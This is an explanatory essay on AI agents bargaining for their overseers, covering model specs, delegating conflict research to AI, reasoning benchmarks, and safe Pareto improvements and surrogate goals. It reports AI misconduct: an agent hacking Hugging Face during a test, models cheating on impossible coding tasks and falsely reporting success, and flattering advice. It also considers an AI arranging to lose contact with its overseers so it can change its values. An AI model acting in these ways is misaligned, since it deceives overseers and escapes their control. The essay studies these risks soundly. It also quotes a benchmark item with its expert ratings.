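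Overseers can also loosen some of the rules. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October revision made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change because the principle used to have the highest level of authority, although the change may make little practical difference given what users could already authorize. The Spec's absolute ban on helping with serious violence remains, so the looser rule matters more for commercial and legal threats than for military ones.

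Caution can do harm in bargaining, where doing nothing is also a choice. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has models default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict. That is sensible when the alternative is deleting files or sending an email that can't be recalled. But the two furniture makers paid full price for their timber because their assistants held out until the deadline had passed. In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI says it wants models to minimize irreversible actions and favor reversible ones, but also to weigh this against finishing the task quickly and effectively. An assistant with an hour left before a deadline has to know its overseer well to decide which matters more.

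Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. A spending limit makes a good rule because anyone can check whether a model has kept to it. A rule against rash commitments is much harder to write, because whether a commitment is rash depends on what the other side is likely to do. An assistant with good judgment might handle such cases better than one that follows rules, but it would be harder to predict, both for its overseer and for the other side, which has to decide whether to believe its promises.

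An assistant can have good rules and a good character on paper and still behave badly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The article also recalls that OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Such an agent might also take hostile action in a real dispute without asking first.

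Even if models followed the rules perfectly, each developer's rules would cover only its own models. If a careful assistant pauses to consult its overseer and a rival assistant doesn't, the rival may commit first and take the larger share.

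## Which work can wait for capable assistants and which cannot

Even a careful assistant is of little use if it arrives after a rival's assistant has committed. The fourth premise of the argument for delegating is that capable and aligned assistants will exist before the dangerous bargains arise. If so, people could also leave the research on bargaining failure to those assistants.

### The case for waiting

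Suppose a team of researchers could answer some question about commitments in five years, and that just as they finish, AI systems arrive that do research a hundred times as fast. The systems could have answered the question from scratch in 18 days, so the team's work made the answer available only 18 days earlier. Unless something terrible would have happened in those 18 days, the team should have worked on something else.

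The hundredfold figure is only a guess. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, five years of research would take six months. They expect the biggest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Much of bargaining theory needs only reasoning, so it may speed up more than most subjects.

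Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni want people to work on AI conflict, but they accept much of this argument in their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They agree that aligned assistants could probably do the research far faster, and they advise people to drop the questions that can wait. They would still work now on how to stop intent-aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions, which later research could not reverse. They would also study how AI systems come to have preferences that favor conflict, such as spite. Waiting for aligned assistants doesn't help if alignment fails, but developers might still be able to keep a misaligned system from being spiteful. Measuring and training cooperation in today's language models could help with both problems.

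Rival systems might also become compatible without anyone studying the problem. Torges imagines two labs whose early systems interact badly. Each lab adjusts its system until the two work well together, without understanding what went wrong, and the fix carries over to their more powerful successors. Or a third company might sell a bargaining component so good that every developer adopts it. Torges thinks the chance that trial and error works depends on how fast and smoothly AI improves. Trial and error also requires early failures that people can survive and learn from.

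### Dangers that come early and chances that pass

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for capable assistants, such as those posed by nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They would not wait if the danger comes before capable assistants do, if the chance to act passes first, or if leaders can't or won't use the assistants. All three of these problems could occur in bargaining between AI systems.

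Committing a machine to a demand may take little skill. A government could already program an automated weapon to fire if a foreign ship crosses a line. Choosing a demand that won't lead to disaster is much harder, because it depends on what the other side has done or is about to do. AI systems may therefore make dangerous commitments well before any AI researcher can identify the safe ones. Suppose two rival states put assistants in charge of their missile defenses in March, and systems that can work out a safe way to bargain arrive in September. If the assistants irrevocably commit to incompatible demands in June, the later systems will not be able to undo the mistake.

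Faster progress would shorten this dangerous interval but also leave people less time to react during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

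Sometimes people can postpone a danger they don't yet know how to handle. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, so that superintelligent advisers can help decide how to govern those systems. Two states could also agree to keep irrevocable threats out of automated systems until they have better advice. They would have to negotiate this agreement without the advisers, but that is much easier than agreeing on a theory of fair bargaining.

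Early rules can last a long time. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stayed in effect almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The first rules on what an AI may promise or threaten on a state's behalf could last as long, and so could a developer's early decisions about how its assistants negotiate. Bad rules can last too, so if people don't yet understand a problem, they may do better to write a rule that expires.

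Other work has to start early because people are slow. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would always speed this up dramatically. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Suppose two governments want to verify what code is running on each other's computers. An AI might design a good scheme in an afternoon, but the governments would still have to train inspectors, pass laws that let foreigners into secret buildings, and persuade their generals that the engineers are right about what the scheme proves. The leaders may also be hard to replace, since political terms last for years.

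Even if good assistants are built in time, decision-makers may not use them. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Leaders may also distrust an AI's advice or follow it only when it agrees with their intuitions. Officials could already listen to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. However good the assistant is, a president might ignore its correct warning that demanding 65 per cent of a disputed sea carries a one-in-three risk of war, and instead trust an old friend who insists that the other side always backs down.

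A flattering assistant might simply agree with the friend. Developers can work on this problem now by setting standards for how AI advisers should behave, and governments can get their staff used to secure AI tools before a crisis. Both sides in a dispute also need good advice, because a badly advised government can start a war even if its rival is well advised and trying to prevent one.

### Signing before the race is over

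Rivals racing to build superintelligence could miss their chance to make a deal if they wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might want this beforehand, because they would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to share.

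On average, a sure 20 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of everything yield the same amount. A country prefers the sure share only if the first fifth is worth more to it than the last fifth. This is plausible, since the first fifth might feed and protect its whole population, while the last might pay for a few more luxuries. Economists represent such preferences with a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as the country gets more. If the function is a square root, for example, the sure share is worth about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2.

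Suppose country A has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and country B has a 20 per cent chance. The table compares a winner-take-all race with a binding agreement to split power and resources 80–20.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the race, no deal** | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Binding 80–20 split** | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| **After A has won, no deal** | 1 | 0 |

Before the race, both countries prefer the split. Once A has won, the same split would cost it 0.11, so it refuses.

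The opportunity for this deal can pass long before the race ends. If A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth 0.90 to A, slightly more than the split, so A will demand better terms. If A falls behind instead, B will demand them. Neither knows which way the odds will move, and both dislike the uncertainty, so they have a reason to sign early.

A would accept any sure share above 64 per cent, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and by the same reasoning B would accept any share above 4 per cent. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives A between 64 and 96 per cent than race, but they may still disagree about which split to choose. More caution widens the range. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American government guidelines that put relative risk aversion, a measure of how sharply the curve bends, at 1.4, compared with 0.5 for the square root. At 1.4, if the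 loser keeps 1 per cent, A would accept any share above about 16 per cent and B any share above about 2 per cent.

That figure comes from rules for weighing the costs and benefits of public policy. Political leaders may value power quite differently. If B's leader cares only about being the stronger side, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth nothing, so a one-in-five chance of winning is better. At any point in the race, that leader will sign only a deal that gives B the larger share.

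Somebody also has to enforce the winner's promise, although the winner may be more powerful than everyone else combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such commitments credible and hope that AI could help. But the two sides need the deal while the race is still open, and the tools to enforce it may come only from the AI systems that decide the race. In the meantime, governments can try to keep any one party from gaining that much power. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. That might protect these countries from one another, but it would not reassure China.

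### The advantages of not knowing

Torges makes a similar argument about the companies building AI. He thinks today's developers are better placed than later, more far-sighted agents to agree on how their systems will bargain, because they are less sure of their own values, which standard of fairness would suit them, and what any particular agreement would lead to. But they are much surer that a catastrophic conflict between their systems would be bad.

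The concert game illustrates the advantage. In the version with payoffs of 4, 1 for Bach and 2, 2 for Stravinsky, Row and Column ranked the three standards of fairness in opposite orders. The last column of the table shows each friend's expected payoff if they had to choose a standard before learning who would be Row, with equal chances of either role.

| Standard of fairness | Row gets | Column gets | Expected before roles are known |
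|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Largest product (Nash) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Best for the worse-off friend | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both friends now prefer the largest total, so they have nothing to argue about.

The agreement holds only while both friends are uncertain enough. A friend who thinks the chance of being Row is below one third will prefer the standard that favors the worse-off party. Suppose both think that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of being Row. That friend expects 3.4 from the largest total and 2 from the standard that favors the worse-off party. The other expects 1.6 and 2, so they disagree again. A company that knows it is clearly ahead of its rivals lacks the uncertainty that Torges's argument needs. The argument works best for developers who are closely matched, or who don't yet know what their systems will bargain about.

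Torges also expects human bargainers to care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning a larger share, because people fear losses and respond weakly to very large numbers. This could help, but fear of losses can also make people stubborn. A government that already considers an island its own will treat any compromise over it as a loss.

Torges's final reason is that people often don't know which deals are efficient. He quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know this at the start try to force the other side to accept the deal that favors them. Those who don't know have to explore the options together, which makes a long deadlock less likely.

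Young also saw that negotiators' ignorance can make them miss gains for both sides. Suppose two developers agree that their systems will always split whatever is in dispute in half. Years later the systems are dividing a port and a mine. The port is worth 10 to one side and nothing to the other, while the mine is worth nothing to the first side and 10 to the second. Halving both gives each side 5, but giving each side the one it needs would give each 10.

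That mistake is easy to repair, because both sides gain from a trade. If the trade falls through, they still have the original agreement, which is much better than a war. So if the parties can change an agreement by mutual consent, terms that waste something need not do lasting damage. One-sided terms are more dangerous. Suppose the developers agree to divide resources in proportion to computing power, and one of them then finds a much cheaper way to make chips. The terms now favor that developer, so it will refuse to change them, and the other may decide it would do better to break the agreement.

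It is therefore easier to agree on a procedure or a fallback than on how to divide things in situations that nobody can yet picture. In practice, developers would probably have to agree on how to train their systems rather than on formulas. Torges points out that a neural network may hold its priors and its rules for accepting deals only implicitly, so developers would coordinate on things like rewards and learning environments. They could also build a single system together, but they would first have to bargain over shares in it, as they would in a merger of two AIs.

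### Research that a computer can check

Whether the research can wait also depends on whether AI will be able to do it. There is little doubt that it will in mathematics. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model, one of the strongest current ones, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems.

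Parts of bargaining research are mathematics, such as Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that private information must block some good trades and the proofs about programs that read each other's code. A researcher could ask a model for a better trading scheme and have a computer check the proof that no trader gains by lying. People can delegate much of this work today instead of waiting for future assistants.

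A proof checker can't verify that a theorem's assumptions fit the case at hand. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that neither party can prove what the good is worth to it. Deciding whether this describes two governments with partly inspectable AI systems takes judgment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. In some work, such as raising a benchmark score, they only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they check the mathematics or whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and arguments about the distant future, people can't use these checks and must mostly think about the arguments. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating work that people can test or prove, but much less sure about conceptual research, where he thinks people have a weaker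 record of reaching agreement.

Bargaining research includes both empirical and conceptual work. An AI could run a million simulated negotiations and count how many fail. It could also study which training methods produce stubborn agents, and people could check the results by repeating the experiment. The conceptual questions include which standard of fairness an overseer should adopt and how an agent should act when its counterpart reasons much as it does.

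### Questions without an answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a conceptual question as one that people can't check against a known answer or settle by an accepted method, but can make progress on by weighing arguments. One of its examples is the question of what makes one equilibrium fair when a game has several, which is the bargaining problem.

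In one test of models' skill, the models judge objections to arguments. One of the arguments is meant to show that purely factual premises can prove a moral conclusion. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains the word "ought". It fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The problem is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Three experts rated the bad objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9.

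This was among that model's worst mistakes. GPT-5, the best model in the study, had an average ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

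Scores have risen since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests into a single score, on which random guessing gets 0. Judging arguments counts for 60 per cent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this test measures how closely a model's ratings correlate with those of experts. Logical consistency counts for 20 per cent. For example, a model that gives a treaty a 30 per cent chance of lasting shouldn't give a 40 per cent chance that the treaty lasts and trade grows. The remaining 20 per cent is for reasoning about decisions when others can predict the agent or are similar to it.

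The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the experts disagree somewhat about the arguments. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and newer models have come out since August. If the trend continues, models should approach the highest achievable score in the second half of 2027. This favors waiting, but the test measures only whether models can recognize a good argument, and someone studying commitment races also has to think of one.

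Cooper and colleagues point to a wider gap between what AI can do with and without easy feedback. They cite a 2026 report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress was easy to verify.

The test of decisions involving predictors and copies bears most directly on bargaining between similar AIs. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the test's questions have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes one question of this type, in which Alice is about to face a predictor that has filled transparent boxes with money based on what it expected her to do. The question is whether she should buy a sleep mask and wear it.

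Another 130 questions are about attitudes and have no agreed answer. In one, also printed in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. One chooses first, the other doesn't see its choice, and the question is whether to cooperate. Acausal theories of rational choice favor cooperating, and theories that count only what a choice will cause favor defecting. A model can work out exactly what each theory recommends and still have to decide which to follow. If two governments' assistants decide differently, one may cooperate, expecting the other to do the same, and lose.

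Current models do seem to agree about a related puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A 2024 study by Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* retested this on models from early 2026 and found that they now agree on that choice. This might help similar systems cooperate, but developers might train these attitudes differently in future.

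DiGiovanni notes that improvements in AI don't automatically correct such attitudes, so later systems' incentives might depend on the attitudes of earlier people and AIs. This is a problem for leaving the question to future AI researchers, because earlier training may already have inclined them towards one answer.

DiGiovanni wrote this agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026. The center plans to delegate some of its open questions to AI assistants as they improve, including how attitudes of this kind affect the incentive to use safe Pareto improvements. It wants people to study now which early decisions could rule those methods out. DiGiovanni reports that the models of the time were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background. This is weaker evidence than the test scores because it is an informal impression of models that are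 now outdated, but it concerns the research that people propose to delegate.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

An AI system that does alignment research badly does less harm if people can tell. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that people often won't be able to, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Some alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically wrong. If developers train a model to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that people don't notice. A model may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't know to look for them.

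AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch this behavior fairly easily in these programming tests because they know the tasks are impossible. Nobody has an equivalent check for a claim that a bargaining policy would prevent war.

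In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works badly for alignment, because a mistake might not appear until somebody has deployed a dangerous system. Great-power bargaining has the same difficulty. A government can test an assistant's advice in many trade disputes, but nuclear crises are too rare and dangerous to test it the same way.

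Evidence can also look stronger than it is when studies share errors. Suppose an AI produces three studies in favor of a policy, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all depend on the same assumption about how rivals behave. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common in AI research than in human research, because the same model, or models with similar training, will do most of the AI research.

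A shared error can occasionally help in bargaining. If two governments' AI researchers make the same mistake about what counts as fair, their demands may still be compatible. But if both overestimate how readily rivals back down, both will demand too much.

Carlsmith thinks people can use the research that AI does well to learn how to supervise the rest. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, and on whether a model that is honest and careful where people can check its work stays that way where they can't. He calls safely automating alignment research a real possibility, but warns that developers might not leave enough time for it or spend enough on it. The same method could help with research on bargaining. Researchers could insert known errors into papers on commitment and test whether an AI reviewer finds them, though experts would have to write those papers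 first.

People can also speed up the arrival of competent assistants. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting expert data and writing well-defined questions now, since getting help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal when everything is moving fast. For the tests of conceptual reasoning, for example, experts have made 2,140 ratings of arguments. If each took ten minutes, the ratings took about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, which is little work for a way to tell which models to trust with such questions. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model that learned to match the ratings would learn to judge arguments largely as she does.

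## How overseers can lower the cost of failed bargaining in advance

Overseers can make clashes between their AI assistants less destructive even if they don't know how to prevent them all. The most developed proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off. The idea began as a way to deflect threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

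### A clash without armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army and whether to claim the desert. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Army, claims | Army, yields | No army, claims | No army, yields |
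|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, claims** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yields** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. If both then claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own but whose actions it can't predict.

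The parliaments can still improve the outcome if each publicly binds its commission to choose between the two options without an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as worth −3. A parliament could do this by tying the commission's pay to those numbers. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise the other country could invade. The commissions now face the same numbers as they would have with armies, so they should claim or yield exactly when they would have before. But if both claim, the two leaders meet in the desert without soldiers, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

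Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the overseers tell their agents to play instead. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the agents would reach in Γ, which the overseers can't predict, and let u give the overseers' real payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every overseer. Oesterheld and Conitzer get this certainty by assuming that agents never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

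The gain depends on how often the countries would have fought. If each commission claims the desert one time in four, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. The improvement raises this average to 1. If both commissions would always have claimed the desert, it raises each country's payoff from −3 to 1.

A simple compromise lacks this advantage. If each parliament is confident the other will back down, each expects 2 and will reject any deal worth 1. Both can still accept the unarmed version, because a parliament that turns out to be right still gets 2.

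In the 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni gives a more general definition that doesn't require agents to play a substitute game. Let p be the list of programs that the agents will follow. A safe Pareto improvement is a transformation f such that, for every p in some set P, each agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p. A larger P means the guarantee covers more ways of bargaining.

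Aliceland and Bobbesia had a harmless way to clash, but many conflicts have none. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs one for a game of Chicken in which two drivers get −9 each if both dare, 5 and 1 if only one dares, and 3 each if both swerve. Instead of driving at each other, the drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. They then carry out an outcome with the highest total, 6, and make payments so that each ends up with exactly what the written choices would have given. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 units over. The drivers sell the right to this surplus beforehand. If a buyer thinks there is one chance in 36 that both will write "dare", the right is worth two thirds of a unit, and each driver gains a third of a unit.

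Nobody crashes, and neither driver has a new reason to dare. But when both dare, they still pay an amount as bad for them as a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players have no budget limits. Two companies might be able to make such payments, but no government could pay a fine as bad as a nuclear war.

### Threats against something worthless

With a surrogate goal, only one side has to change its agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has already given his AI agent the additional goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and the agent cares about this exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten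 to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wanted. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, just as she would have with the advertisements, but Bob loses nothing.

If the two threats cost the same and work equally well, Alice has no reason to switch. DiGiovanni proposes making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. For example, Bob's agent could be as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $99 as when she threatens to spend $100 on advertising. If the agent refuses 40 per cent of the time, switching saves Alice an average of 40 cents per threat. If the advertisements would have cost Bob $5,000, switching saves him an average of $2,000 per threat.

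Alice must also believe that the agent has really changed. Baumann's 2017 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers the case where she thinks the change is a trick and threatens the advertisements after all. Because the agent still cares about them too, Bob is no worse off than if he had never tried.

The right exchange rate is harder to set when Alice has private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what it would cost her to carry out each threat, for example in damage to her reputation. If the advertisements would cost Alice $150, Bob's rate lets her make an equally effective threat for $99, so she may start threatening people more often. If they would cost her only $80, she will stick to the advertisements.

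### Keeping the demand, dropping the weapon

In a simulated conflict, both sides accept a simulated outcome instead of fighting when bargaining fails. In the earlier example, states A and B have bound themselves to incompatible demands for a territory, and so face a war worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that the states tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives A the territory with a 60 per cent probability, its chance of winning the war. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Both expect less than they demanded but more than they would get by fighting, and they don't have to agree on what is fair.

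If the states disagree about the odds, they could simulate the war and honor the result. Single combat, which DiGiovanni mentions as a historical precedent, also worked only if the losing army accepted the result.

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe such arrangements as renegotiation programs, which first check whether the other side is using one too. If not, the program bargains as its owner originally planned. If so, it still makes its original demand, but if the demands clash, it proposes an outcome that is better for both sides and carries it out if the other program proposes the same one.

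In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor, and each will try to seize control if the talks fail. A plans to demand 50 per cent of the successor's values whatever happens. B plans to demand 80 per cent and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands total 130 per cent, so A refuses and B sets off the device.

With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. These demands clash, so each proposes that both try to seize control without using doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, they do so. Suppose each has an even chance of winning this struggle, and the struggle destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each then expects 40 per cent instead of nothing. If they held a lottery instead, each would expect 50 per cent. If only one of them has a renegotiation program, B sets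 off the device as before.

B's threat is as effective under this arrangement as it would be without it. If A had originally planned to yield to the device, its renegotiation program would yield too, even though B would never have used the device. If the threat were weaker, B would have no reason to accept the arrangement. But keeping the threat effective also gives A a reason to change its plan.

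### Reasons to refuse

Suppose bandits rob caravans at swordpoint, and each side ends up with 3 because the struggle ruins some of the goods. The bandits offer to come unarmed if the merchants will hand over the goods as though the bandits had swords. Each side would then get 4. But merchants who know the bandits are unarmed can hire drivers who resist, which gives the merchants 9 and the bandits −1. Bandits who expect this will keep their swords.

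The merchant may do this without planning to. If drivers who resist bring home more money, the merchant will tend to keep them and let the others go. Similarly, an AI developer that has made conflict less damaging could end up favoring assistants that resist, by repeatedly choosing the version that gets the best deals.

DiGiovanni therefore expects parties to accept an improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. Under a condition called participation independence, an agent demands the same amount as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to demand what it would have chosen if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that its counterpart would refuse to take part.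 It meets the first condition but not the second, because the prospect of a harmless clash has raised its demand, so it is now more likely to get into a real conflict with anyone who stays out.

If counterparts insist on the stricter condition, it matters whether the AI gets its surrogate goal before or after the demand is chosen. An AI that already has the goal chooses its demand knowing it would hate to see the threat carried out. An owner who chooses the demand first and plans to add the goal later has much less to fear. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

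The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use. In a variant of the desert dispute, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second harmless way to clash, in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. Aliceland prefers this version and Bobbesia prefers the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever improvement the other demands, since both are better than war. But a country known to do this will usually get the smaller share of the gain.

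Letting players pay each other doesn't remove this disagreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine. With payments, safe improvements existed in far more of these games and brought larger gains. But payments also tended to make choosing between improvements a harder bargaining problem, because each extra unit for one player could come from the other.

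Oesterheld points out a gap in the justification. The proof for Aliceland and Bobbesia compares the improvement only with telling the commissions to do their best. Aliceland might instead order its commission to invade whatever happens. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bobbesia will then yield, its expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 from the improvement in the symmetric case. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that two countries can make the improvement stable by punishing any departure from it, so neither gains by leaving once both have adopted it, but this doesn't explain why Aliceland would adopt it. One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on every plan a country might have, including invading.

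### When each agent prefers to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to lower the cost of failed bargaining by building improvements that an agent could add to any program, without assuming that the agents predict each other correctly. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first time slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

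Suppose each assistant can add a clause that switches to the third slot if their choices clash. If the other assistant has no matching clause, the first plays as it would have without one. If the clauses match, a clash gives both owners 1 instead of 0. So an assistant never does worse by adding the clause, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The clause still requires both assistants to choose the same fallback. In a second result, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks, and the programs choose from the overlap. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by including enough fallbacks to guarantee both sides a minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff a side gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the meeting example it is 1 for each owner, because each would get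 1 by accepting the other's favorite slot. An agent therefore can't get more from the guaranteed fallback than by giving way, so it shouldn't bargain harder just to reach it.

A guarantee of at least the surrender payoff matters most when war is worse than surrender, as Torges thinks it was for both sides in the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gives A nothing new in the dispute over the territory, where A expects 0.5 from war and 0 from complete surrender. The guarantee also leaves potential gains unclaimed, since both owners may end up with 1 when either of the other slots would have given one of them 3.

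The fallback may also encourage stubbornness. Insisting on the first slot could leave the first owner with 0 if there were no fallback, but with it the owner gets at least 1, the same as from giving way, so the assistant risks nothing by insisting. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the 2024 program offers its fallback too freely, which gives a counterpart little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The apparent remedy is to withdraw the offer from any counterpart that does so, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that this works.

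The proofs also assume that agents choose their programs independently and can read each other's code exactly. Unpublished work by DiGiovanni and others suggests that the argument doesn't need independent choices, but they haven't yet checked this carefully. Exact reading matters because an agent needs to know how its counterpart would have behaved without the improvement. If agents can see only whether a counterpart uses safe improvements, some may demand more from every counterpart that does, which would put those counterparts at a disadvantage. Surrogate goals might need less inspection, since a counterpart could perhaps verify only the new goal.

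### Whether AIs would do this unaided

If these improvements help everyone, capable AI systems have a strong reason to discover and adopt them without help from people. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably do so by default, but thinks the potential conflicts are large enough to justify making this more likely. Systems that reason well in general might not think carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and conflicts might break out before anyone adopts the improvements.

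People might also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, developers who want to prevent misalignment forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change, so the surviving AI can't adopt a surrogate goal even though it would help. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

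Developers might reasonably hesitate to let an AI adopt a surrogate goal, because an AI that wanted to change its values for another reason could call the new goal a surrogate or arrange to lose contact with them. They could avoid some of this risk by approving particular surrogate goals in advance. They may not need to change the AI's values at all. DiGiovanni notes that an agent only has to respond to the harmless threat against the surrogate as it would to the real one, and a rule about how it answers threats could achieve this.

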